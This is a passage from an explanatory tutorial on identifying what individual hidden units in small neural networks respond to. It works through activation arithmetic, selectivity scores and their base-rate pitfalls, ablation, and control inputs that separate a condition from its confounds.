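# Identifying what a single neuron responds to in a small neural network

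## What it means for a hidden unit to track a condition

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. The network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or a code for each letter, and produces another list as its answer. Between the two are layers of hidden units, or neurons, each of which turns the numbers it receives into one new number. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what a hidden unit responds to, and the result often makes little sense to a person looking at it. Sometimes, though, a researcher finds a unit whose output follows something nameable. For example, the output may be high inside quotation marks and low outside them, or high whenever a simulated animal is outside a food zone. The researcher then says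 that the unit tracks that condition, where a condition is any property that an input either has or lacks.

The method comes from single-cell recording in neuroscience. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, describe the standard procedure as varying the stimulus and noting what makes the cell fire. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did this in the visual cortex in 1959 and found cells that respond to edges at particular places. An extreme version of this selectivity is the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one complex, meaningful thing, such as one's grandmother. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the name to a tall tale that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969, and the serious version of the idea to the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski two years earlier. On the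 rival view, a pattern of activity across many cells, rather than any single cell, represents the grandmother. Gross notes that even the most selective face cells usually respond weakly to other faces, and Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, treats the grandmother cell as an instructive failure. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for such cells in an artificial network that makes predictions from tables of data. They found a few moderately selective neurons, but none that responded exclusively, or almost exclusively, to one concept.

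### One unit, computed by hand

A hidden unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function:

$$a = f(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of incoming numbers, $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is the bias, and $w \cdot x$ is the sum of each incoming number times its weight. The unit's activation is $a$. A common choice for $f$ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

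In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) work through a unit with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, no bias, and inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The products are 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606. Their sum, 0.666, is positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. Almost all of it comes from the third input, so for inputs like these the unit's output roughly tracks that input. A bias would act as a threshold, since a bias of −0.7, for example, would lower the total to −0.034 and the unit would output zero.

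In a plain feed-forward network, each unit has one activation per input. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time. At each step, its hidden units receive the current input and the hidden units' activations from the previous step. Each unit therefore has one activation per time step, and that activation can depend on anything earlier in the sequence. This lets a unit track a condition that can't be determined from the current character alone, such as being inside a quotation.

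A tiny example comes from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks that the Alignment Research Center published in January 2026. One of them has sixteen hidden units and 432 weights. It receives ten numbers one after another and has to output the position of the second-largest, which it gets right 95.3% of the time. ARC noticed that two of its units, numbers 2 and 4, receive almost nothing from the other fourteen. After rescaling and rounding their weights, the pair comes down to this, with $x_t$ for the number arriving at step $t$:

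$$a_2(t) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(a_2(t-1) + a_4(t-1)\big)$$

$$a_4(t) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_t - a_2(t-1) - a_4(t-1)\big)$$

Both start at zero. The sequence 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 gives:

| Step | Number | Unit 2 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Unit 2 holds the highest number before the current one, or zero if none was above zero. Unit 4 outputs the amount by which the current number exceeds that value, or zero if it doesn't. So unit 4 is active when the current number is a new high. This is only approximately true of the real network, because its weights are not round numbers.

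A transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and applies the same hidden units at every token, so each unit again has one activation per token. Context reaches the unit through attention, a mechanism that moves information between positions, rather than through its own past activations. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2022) treats a neuron as the list of its activations over a body of text, one per word. If the condition applies to a whole sentence, the researcher first has to reduce that sentence's activations to one number, for instance by averaging, and the choice of method can affect the result.

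### Correlation, specificity and use

"Unit 4 tracks new highs" can mean that the unit's activation correlates with new highs (correlation), that it responds to new highs themselves rather than to something that tends to accompany them (specificity), or that the network relies on the activation to produce its output (use). People often confuse these meanings, but each needs its own evidence.

Correlation is the cheap one. The researcher runs many inputs through the network, labels each as having or lacking the condition, and compares the activations. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, call this property sensitivity and give it a formula. Write $s$ for the condition and $r$ for the response. Then

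$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}$$

where $H(s)$ is the uncertainty about whether the condition holds and $I(s;r)$ is the part of that uncertainty which disappears once the response is known. A value of 1 means that the activation gives the condition away every time, and 0 means that it is no help at all.

Conditions often occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one a unit tracks. ARC tests its network on random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The tenth number in such a sequence is the highest so far one time in ten, but about nine times in ten if it is above 2. A unit that responded only to large numbers would therefore also correlate with new highs. Largeness here is a confound, another property that occurs with the condition in the data and could explain the unit's response.

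A control input settles the matter because the condition and the rival explanation predict different activations for it. The sequence 0.9, 0.8 ends on a fairly large number that is not a new high, while the sequence 0.1, 0.2 ends on a small number that is. A detector of size should respond more to the final 0.8 than to the final 0.2. The equations give unit 4 an activation of 0 for the final 0.8 and 0.1 for the final 0.2, so size alone cannot explain its response.

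Pohl and colleagues illustrate the same point with apples. Suppose a neural response goes with ripeness, but in the variety on the table the red apples tend to be the ripe ones. The response may be to colour. The remedy is a variety that can be ripe while green. In their notation, with $n$ for the confound, the quantity to look at is

$$\text{conditional sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r \mid n)}{H(s \mid n)}$$

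which is how much the response reveals about ripeness among apples of the same colour. It is instructive to see what happens when ripe apples are always red and unripe ones always green. Once the colour is known, nothing about ripeness remains uncertain, so the fraction becomes zero divided by zero. No statistical ingenuity will rescue that dataset, and somebody has to go and find different apples.

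A response can pass this test and still vary with colour. Pohl and colleagues therefore list invariance as a separate criterion, which requires that the response not change with colour when ripeness is fixed. Unit 4 falls a little short of this. It activates for new highs, but its activation level depends on the margin, and larger numbers tend to exceed the previous high by more. Terminology in this area is inconsistent. Pohl and colleagues use "specificity" for the share of the response's variability that the condition explains, while *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) uses it as above, for a response that persists when the rival property is controlled for. The 2022 paper also notes that all these criteria are matters of degree. Whatever term is used, a test can show specificity only against the confounds that someone thought to include.

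The remaining question is whether the network uses the unit's activity, since a unit may follow a condition perfectly while nothing downstream depends on it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) allows for this case, in which an internal state carries information relevant to the system's goals in an easily readable format, but the system ignores it. Finding that the activation also predicts the network's output is only weak evidence of use. Pohl and colleagues describe a brain area that is active only because activity spills over from a neighbouring area that drives the behaviour. Recordings from the first area would correlate with both the stimulus and the behaviour, even though it plays no part in producing the behaviour.

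So the evidence has to come from an intervention. Ablation removes a unit's influence by replacing its activation, most simply with zero. Clamping holds the activation at a chosen value whatever the input. In the two-unit example, if unit 4 is held at zero throughout, unit 2 receives no input and also stays at zero, so the running maximum never forms. If unit 4 is clamped at 0.4, unit 2 rises by 0.4 at every step, as it would if each number exceeded the previous maximum by that much. These two equations aren't enough to determine whether the network's final answers get worse, so one has to run the whole network to find out.

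The direction of the change in output matters. If silencing a unit lowers accuracy, the unit affects the output, but it may not be the network's signal for the condition. A better model is an experiment by Salzman and colleagues (cited by Pohl and colleagues), in which electrically stimulating neurons that prefer one direction of motion pushed monkeys' reports towards that direction. Even a result like that doesn't replace control inputs. If unit 4 had detected size and the network used size, silencing it would also have changed the answers.

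Evidence from image-recognition networks suggests that a unit's clear response to a condition is a poor guide to whether the network uses that unit. Barrett and colleagues review experiments that measured how selective each unit was for one class of image and how much accuracy fell when the unit was removed. There was little relation between the two. A weak relation appeared when only the class that suffered most was considered (a correlation of about −0.22). Some highly selective units were critical for a single class, but many were unimportant. Feucht and Bau describe a critical "snow" unit in a scene classifier. Removing it lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%, but its response to snow alone would not have shown that it was critical.

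### What a small network allows

A neuroscientist records from a sample of cells and can rarely silence exactly one. Barrett and colleagues point out that an experimenter working with an artificial network can record every unit at once for any stimulus, knows every connection, and can ablate exactly the units they choose. This is also true of large networks in principle, but small ones make it practical to be exhaustive.

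In a small network, silencing every unit in turn is routine. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports doing this in a recurrent network that moves along a simulated track and selects where to stop. For each neuron, the experimenters ran full trials with its signals to the other recurrent neurons set to zero and its connections to the output intact, then measured how far the most probable stopping place had moved. Because they measured this for every neuron, a striking effect from one can be compared with the effects of all the others.

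Finding a group of neurons that jointly track a condition is harder than finding a single one. Sajjad and colleagues note that it would mean ablating all possible combinations. A computer can test all 65,536 combinations of 16 units. But the output of one layer of BERT, a 2018 language model that is small by current standards, has 768 units, and the number of their combinations is 232 digits long, which is far too many to test.

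If a network has few enough possible inputs, a researcher can test all of them. A network that receives ten binary symbols has only 1,024 possible inputs. Recording a unit on all of them lets the researcher calculate correlation and specificity exactly, with no untested inputs left to change the result. Any other description that agrees with the condition on all 1,024 inputs is equivalent to it. Testing every input quickly becomes impractical for larger input spaces, since twenty characters from an alphabet of 27 already allow about 4 × 10²⁸ strings.

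When inputs are real numbers, it is impossible to list them all, but sometimes they can be divided into a few regions and each region checked. The smallest network that ARC analyses has two hidden units and ten weights, and it must indicate the smaller of two numbers. Its output follows a linear formula within each of six regions, so checking those six covers every possible input. The check predicts about one error in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC more or less understands the network with 32 weights. For the network with 432 weights, checking every region is no longer workable because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so ARC studied individual units. It could write down what five of the sixteen units compute, but it has no such description for the other eleven, most of which have much denser connections.

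## Recording every unit and ranking the candidates

Sajjad and colleagues call it concept search when a researcher starts with a unit and looks for a condition that fits it, and neuron search when the researcher starts with a condition and looks for units that respond to it. A claim that some unit tracks quotations usually comes from a neuron search. In a small network the search can cover every unit, and most of the work is record-keeping. The researcher labels a set of inputs, records all units on all of them, reduces each unit's record to a single score and sorts the units by that score. The labels, the way the recordings are summarized and the choice of score all affect which unit ranks first, and two reasonable scores can put quite different units at the top.

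### Labels, recordings and summaries

Inputs that have the condition are usually easy to find, but choosing the inputs that lack it takes more thought, because the search can only find units that respond to some difference between the two groups. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched language models for neurons that respond to any of over 100 properties of text, and they use a neuron for politicians as an example. If the researcher compares politicians' names with other people's names, a unit that responds to anything political will score as well as one that responds only to politicians. A unit that responds to any person will also score well if the comparison is with random words, since few of those concern people.

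Recording produces a table with one column per unit and one row per input. If the condition can change within an input, the table has one row per time step or token instead. For example, each character may be inside or outside a quotation, so each gets its own row and label. For ARC's network of sixteen units, recording 10,000 sequences of ten numbers at every time step would give 1.6 million activations, which any laptop can hold.

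When a condition applies to a whole sequence, such as being in French, the researcher has to summarize each unit's activations over the sequence as a single number. Suppose one unit outputs 1 at a single word of a twenty-word sentence and 0 elsewhere, while another outputs 0.05 throughout. Both have a mean of 0.05, but their maxima are 1 and 0.05. However, longer sentences offer more chances of a high maximum, so if the French sentences in the data happen to be longer, some units will seem to respond to French for that reason alone. In a recurrent network, the researcher can also use the activation at the last step, which captures only the information the unit still holds at the end. Gurnee and colleagues point out that any such summary hides detail. After averaging over sentences, a unit that fires on French nouns looks much like one that fires on French verbs, so the researcher has to check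 the highest-scoring units word by word.

### Seven scores for one unit

Suppose a unit outputs 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on three inputs that have the condition, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0 on three that lack it. These six numbers are enough to work out the common scores by hand.

The simplest score compares the average activation with the condition, $\mu_1$, and without it, $\mu_0$:

$$d = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{s_p}, \qquad s_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2 + (n_0-1)s_0^2}{n_1+n_0-2}}$$

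Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of inputs in the two groups, $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations within them, and $s_p$ is the pooled standard deviation, the typical spread of activations within a group. The averages are 0.57 and 0.20, the pooled standard deviation is 0.31, and $d$ is 1.18. Dividing by $s_p$ keeps a unit whose activations run into the hundreds from ranking above one that stays between 0 and 1 just because its activations are larger. Because $d$ depends only on averages and spreads, a unit that responds strongly to one kind of quotation and ignores the others can get the same $d$ as a unit that responds moderately to all of them.

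The correlation with the label, coded as 1 or 0, is closely related:

$$r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation over all inputs and $p$ is the share of inputs that have the condition. For the six inputs it is 0.59. The factor with $p$ makes the correlation shrink when the condition is rare. If the averages lie two standard deviations apart and both groups have the same spread, $r$ is 0.71 when half the inputs have the condition and 0.06 when one in 1,000 does. A correlation from one dataset therefore says little about what to expect from another in which the condition is more or less common.

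AUC is short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of condition inputs above a threshold against the share of other inputs above it, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area has a simpler meaning. It is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the condition gets a higher activation than a randomly chosen input without it, counting ties as half:

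$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(a_1 > a_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(a_1 = a_0)$$

The six inputs form nine such pairs, and only one, 0.2 and 0.5, is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Chance gives 0.5. A value far below that means the unit is less active when the condition holds, which can be just as informative. AUC depends only on the order of the activations, not on the size of the gaps between them. It also doesn't depend on how common the condition is.

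The remaining scores, apart from the last, need a threshold above which the unit counts as firing. Write TP for the number of firings on inputs with the condition, FP for the number on inputs without it, and FN for the number of condition inputs on which the unit stays below the threshold. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

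Precision is the share of the unit's firings that occur on inputs meeting the condition, and recall is the share of inputs meeting the condition that make the unit fire. IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of inputs where the unit fires and the condition holds, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. At a threshold of 0.4 the unit fires on 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, which gives a precision of 2/3, a recall of 2/3 and an IoU of 1/2. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 raises them to 3/4, 1 and 3/4. Misses don't lower precision, and false firings don't lower recall, so a unit that always fires has a recall of 1. Both kinds of error lower IoU, but IoU doesn't show which kind occurred. As Gurnee and colleagues explain, high recall with low precision suggests that the unit responds to something broader than the condition, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low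 recall suggests that it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns instead of French.

Thresholds also limit the scores a unit can reach. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, count a unit in an image network as firing on the top 0.5% of its activations, and a ReLU unit in a language network as firing whenever its activation is above zero. If a unit fires on exactly 0.5% of inputs and the condition holds for 0.1%, neither precision nor IoU can exceed 0.2, even if every input that meets the condition activates the unit more strongly than any input that doesn't.

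The class selectivity index comes from neuroscience. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, apply it to networks that sort inputs into classes:

$$\text{selectivity index} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average over all other classes. For activations that are never negative, the index runs from 0 to 1. The six inputs give 0.48 when the two classes are the condition and its absence. Adding 1 to every activation would lower the index to 0.13, although the unit would separate the groups just as well and $d$, $r$ and AUC would not change. Morcos and colleagues also point out that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low index. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron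 selectivity* (2017) uses the name "class selectivity index" for a different quantity, calculated only from the class labels of the images that activate a neuron most.

These scores all work poorly for a unit that outputs middling values when the condition holds and either very high or very low values when it doesn't. The averages can be equal and the AUC 0.5, even though the activation shows whether the condition holds. Mutual information, which Pohl and colleagues use in their measure of sensitivity, would detect such a unit, but it takes more data because it requires estimating the whole distribution of activations.

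### When the condition is rare

Conditions that interest researchers are often rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 has the condition, and a unit fires on 90% of the inputs with it and 1% of the rest. Among a million inputs, the unit fires on 900 of the 1,000 with the condition and 9,990 of the 999,000 without it. Only 900 of its 10,890 firings, about 8%, occur on inputs with the condition.

Its AUC is nevertheless excellent. In a random pair of inputs, one with the condition and one without, the unit fires on the condition input alone with probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. It treats both inputs alike with probability 0.108, and half of that is 0.054. The AUC is the sum, 0.945. The other scores, treating the activation as 1 or 0, come out as follows:

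| Score | Condition in 1 of 2 inputs | Condition in 1 of 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| Correlation | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| AUC | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Selectivity index | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| IoU | 0.89 | 0.08 |

The unit is the same in both columns, but $d$ more than doubles when the condition is rare. This is because the pooled standard deviation then comes almost entirely from inputs without the condition, and the unit hardly varies on those inputs.

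A researcher who tests the unit on a tidy set of half quotations and half other text will see a precision of 99% and may well announce a quotation neuron. On ordinary text the same unit would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. The conversion is simple. If $h$ is the firing rate with the condition and $f$ the firing rate without it, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}$$

With $p$ at 0.001 and $h$ at 0.9, the false firing rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half of the unit's firings to be correct.

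Base rates also matter for the ranking. Suppose the condition holds for 0.1% of inputs. A unit that fires on 90% of condition inputs and 0.1% of the rest has an AUC of 0.9495 and a precision of 47%. A unit that fires on 95% and 1% would rank higher by AUC, at 0.97, but its precision is only 9%. Even at that precision, a firing raises the probability of the condition more than eightyfold, so the sensible next step is to find out what the thousands of false firings have in common.

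Average precision combines the two concerns without requiring a single threshold. The researcher ranks the inputs from highest activation to lowest, calculates the precision up to each input that has the condition, and averages these values. For the six inputs, the values are 1, 1 and 3/4, and their average is 0.92. Sajjad and colleagues report that Suau and colleagues scored neurons this way. Researchers who study rare events outside neural-network interpretation favour similar measures. *VAE-Inf* (2026), whose test cases include card fraud at 0.17% of transactions, warns that when cases are this rare, even a large improvement in finding them may barely change the AUC.

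### Testing the scores with wrong labels

A good score should be highest for the right description of a unit and lower for one that is too narrow or too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a "pets" unit and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires on the dogs and the cat.

| Description | Precision | Recall | IoU |
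|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On recall alone, "dog", "cat" and "pet" are equally good. On precision alone, "animal" ties with "pet". Only IoU puts "pet" ahead of everything else. (In the paper itself the names are the other way round. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the description as a prediction of the unit's firing, so they call "recall" what most people call precision. For the same reason the usual AUC, in which the activation predicts the label, appears in their results as "inverse AUC".)

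They turned the example into two tests and applied them to 18 scores. The missing labels test deletes a random half of the positive labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units. This threshold is lenient, given how badly wrong the altered labels are.

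Correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall and ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU) and one version of the area under the precision–recall curve all passed. The other version, in which the activation ranks the inputs, as in average precision, passed on real units and failed only for idealised units with exactly half of the inputs positive. When half the labels were removed, the usual AUC fell in only 53% of cases and the plain difference in means in 60%.

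The failures occur mainly because the condition is rare. If 1,000 inputs in a million meet the condition, a perfect unit would fire on exactly those 1,000. After the deletion, 500 of its firings count as false, so precision drops from 1 to 0.5. But the AUC only drops from 1 to 0.99975, because those 500 are a tiny share of the 999,500 inputs now counted as lacking the condition.

Oikarinen and colleagues note that these tests are a minimum, so they also compared the scores on units whose function they knew, such as the output units of classifiers, and checked how consistently each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, ahead of IoU at 0.81, the usual AUC at 0.76 and the plain difference in means at 0.70. Output units are convenient for this test because training ties each of them to a class. Hidden units have no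 known correct description to check against, so it is a reasonable guess, though only a guess, that the scores rank in the same order there.

### Conflicting verdicts on the same units

The choice of score has led researchers to opposite conclusions. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures to the same hidden units of AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They recorded about 5,200 units on 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly. One measure was precision among the 60 photographs that activated a unit most. An earlier group had called a unit an "object detector" if this precision exceeded 0.75. Of the 2,239 units that Gale, Martin and colleagues examined in one layer, 1,487 scored above 0.9 on another measure, the class selectivity index, but only 14 had a precision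 above 0.9.

Their best example is unit 1199 in the layer named fc6. Monarch butterflies make up 59 of the 60 photographs that activate it most, for a precision of 0.98, and its selectivity index is 0.92. By either measure it is a butterfly detector, but the collection contains 1,241 Monarchs, so those 59 are only 5% of them, and 72 Monarchs don't activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that best separates Monarchs from other photographs, scoring each threshold by the share of Monarchs above it minus the share of other photographs above it. The best threshold scores 0.82, yet about 99% of the photographs above it show something other than a Monarch. Only one photograph in 580 shows a Monarch, so the arithmetic is the same as for the rare condition above.

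Sometimes the measures don't even agree on which class a unit responds to. People shown synthetic images designed to excite unit 183 in an earlier layer said "dogs", and the photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but its highest selectivity index was for computer monitors. Another unit had an index of 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its top photographs was the orangutan, at 14%. Across all units, the correlation between precision and the selectivity index was only 0.38.

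Gale and colleagues used invented data to show how the index goes wrong. A unit that responds to only one photograph gets a perfect 1 for that photograph's class, even if the class has many other members. Another unit in their data is highly active for every photograph and gets only 0.06, even though every member of one class activates it slightly more than any photograph outside the class does.

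How selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" depends partly on definition. One standard that Gale and colleagues consider reasonable requires a threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, so that recall and precision are both above one half. The 90%-and-1% unit easily meets the recall requirement but fails the precision requirement. Gale and colleagues found no hidden unit in AlexNet that responded more to every member of one class than to anything else. Bowers and colleagues had reported such units, for particular letters or words, in small recurrent networks that had to hold several words in memory at once. The memory task may explain the difference, but Gale and colleagues concede that network size could too.

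### Looking beyond the strongest activations

Most people who want to know what a unit does start with the inputs that activate it most. This is quick and often gives striking results, as it did with the butterflies, but it measures only precision at a very high threshold. It doesn't measure how many condition inputs the unit misses or show what the unit does at ordinary activation levels.

A neuron can respond to something different at ordinary activation levels than at its highest ones. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron in ResNet-50, another image classifier, that responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Anyone who looked only at the highest activations would call it a snow neuron. Oikarinen and Weng also silenced each neuron in turn and added up the size of the change in the network's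 results over all 50,000 inputs. On average, the 100 inputs that activated a neuron most accounted for 1.5% of that total, and the top tenth of inputs accounted for 31%. Those 100 inputs are only 0.2% of the set, so a top input does have a larger effect than an average one, but there are too few of them to account for most of the neuron's effect.

The researcher should plot every activation of each leading candidate, with the inputs that have the condition in one colour and the rest in another. Gale and colleagues use a jitterplot, which shows each input as a dot placed horizontally by its activation and at an arbitrary height, to keep the dots from covering each other. If the two colours form separate clouds, this supports the claim that the unit tracks the condition. A long overlap, or many condition inputs at zero, counts against the claim even if the score is high. The researcher should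 then read a sample of inputs from every part of the activation range. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes visual neurons in monkeys using a model that predicts their responses. For each neuron, it examines the 15 images with the lowest predicted response as well as the 15 with the highest.

Cases where a unit fires but its label doesn't apply often lead to a better description. In an image network that Mu and Andreas studied, the best single label for unit 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best combination of labels, which included pitches, baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields, had an IoU of 0.17. The unit responds to sports fields in general, and "bullring" was the closest single label available.

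### Ranking by the weights of a classifier

Instead of scoring units one at a time, a researcher can train a linear classifier to predict the condition from all of them together:

$$P(\text{condition}) = \sigma(w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_m a_m + b)$$

where $a_1$ to $a_m$ are the activations of the $m$ units and $\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher then ranks the units by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign. This can reveal a group of units that predict the condition only in combination, which scoring units separately will miss. But a large weight doesn't mean that the unit itself tracks the condition. Suppose unit A outputs 1 or 0 for the condition plus some random fluctuation, and unit B outputs the fluctuation alone. Subtracting B from A recovers the condition exactly, so B gets a weight as large as A's, although B on its own reveals nothing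 about the condition.

Duplicate units cause the opposite problem. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, and the choice of penalty changes the ranking. If two identical units need a combined weight of 1, a penalty on squared weights (L2) is lowest when each gets one half. A penalty on absolute weights (L1) is the same however the weight is split, so one unit may get nothing and drop out of the ranking. Sajjad and colleagues therefore associate L1 with finding a few specialised neurons and L2 with finding groups, and describe a mixture as a compromise. They also recommend first rescaling every neuron to the same mean and spread, because a neuron with small activations needs large weights to have any effect.

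Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three such rankings in a multilingual version of BERT. They looked for units that carry grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender, in 156 combinations of language, property and layer. The first ranking used the weights of a linear classifier. The second added units one by one according to how much they helped a classifier that assumes bell-shaped activations. The third, which they call Probeless, used no classifier and ranked units by the difference in their average activations.

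Researchers had usually judged a ranking by training the classifier that produced it on only the top units and measuring its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov object that this confuses a good ranking with a good classifier. To separate the two, they tested each classifier with every ranking, along with reversed and random ones. In about half of the combinations, one classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best units. Memorisation explains part of this. The bell-curve classifier learned randomly assigned word labels better than the linear one did, so some of its accuracy probably came from recognising individual words. With small sets of units, the linear classifier did better on the bell-curve method's choices than on its own.

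Antverg and Belinkov's other objection is that a unit can help a classifier predict tense even if the language model doesn't use that unit for tense. They shifted the activations of the top-ranked units from the average for one grammatical value towards the average for another, and counted how often the model's output changed in that respect alone, as when "makes" becomes "made". Probeless had usually come last at predicting labels, but in this test it usually did best, and with fewer units. For Spanish number in the last layer examined, shifting 80 of its units produced the intended change 40% of the time, while shifting 150 units from the linear ranking produced it 23% of the time. Shifting Probeless's units also caused more unintended errors. When 50 of them were shifted for Spanish gender in an early layer, 49% of the output words were wrong, and only 37% were wrong in the intended way.

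For a claim about a single neuron, scoring each unit separately is a better starting point than a classifier's weights. A classifier is more useful for finding out whether other units add anything. Gurnee and colleagues combine the two. They shortlist the units with the largest differences in means, choose the best $k$ of them, and train a new classifier on those $k$ alone. When $k$ is 1, the result depends on one unit. Testing on new inputs guards against a unit that scored well only by chance. If accuracy on those inputs improves substantially as $k$ grows, the best single unit doesn't carry all the network's information about the condition.

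## Control inputs that separate the condition from its confounds

A unit with a high score may still be responding to a confound. If nearly all the quotations in a collection come from novels, a unit that responds to fiction will score about as well as a unit that responds to quotations, and more text from the same collection won't distinguish them. Several kinds of control input can, and a unit can pass a test that uses one kind but fail a test that uses another.

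### Three units and one confound

Suppose that every input to a network consists of three yes-or-no properties, A, B and C, coded as 1 and 0. A is the condition. The network has three hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2B), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2A + 2C - 1), \qquad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - 1)$$

Suppose a researcher can't see these formulas and has only the recorded activations. In the researcher's data, 95% of the inputs with A also have B, and 95% of the inputs without A also lack B. C is present with probability 1/2, independently of A and B.

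The researcher ranks the units by AUC. For pairs of one input with A and one without, this is the share in which the unit's output is higher for the input with A, with ties counting half. Unit $h_3$ outputs 1 when an input has both A and B, and 0 otherwise. It orders 95% of pairs correctly and ties on the rest, so its AUC is 0.95 + 0.025 = 0.975. Unit $h_1$ orders a pair correctly when the input with A has B and the other input lacks it, which happens in 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of pairs. It ties in another 0.095, so its AUC is 0.9025 + 0.0475 = 0.95. Unit $h_2$ outputs 3 or 1 when A holds and 1 or 0 when it doesn't, depending on C. It ties when both outputs are 1, which happens in a quarter of pairs, and orders the rest correctly, so its AUC is 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875.

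On this evidence $h_3$ is the best candidate and $h_2$ the worst. The complete list of inputs gives a different picture:

| A | B | C | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

If all eight inputs count equally, the AUC is 0.5 for $h_1$, 0.875 for $h_2$ and 0.75 for $h_3$, so $h_2$ moves from last place to first. Unit $h_1$ tracks the confound, and $h_3$ tracks the combination of A and B. Unit $h_2$ tracks A, but it responds just as strongly to C. An activation of 3 means A is present and an activation of 0 means A is absent, but an activation of 1 can mean either A without C or C without A. The formula for $h_2$ treats A and C alike, so a researcher looking for C would find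 the same unit with the same AUC.

### Inputs with only one of the two properties

The simplest control is an input that has the confound but not the condition, which shows whether the confound is enough to activate the unit. For B without A, $h_1$ outputs 2, its highest value, so it can't be a detector of A. Unit $h_3$ outputs 0 for the same input and passes this test, but it fails when the researcher tries A without B, because it outputs 0 there too. The researcher therefore also has to present the condition alone to find out whether the unit needs the confound.

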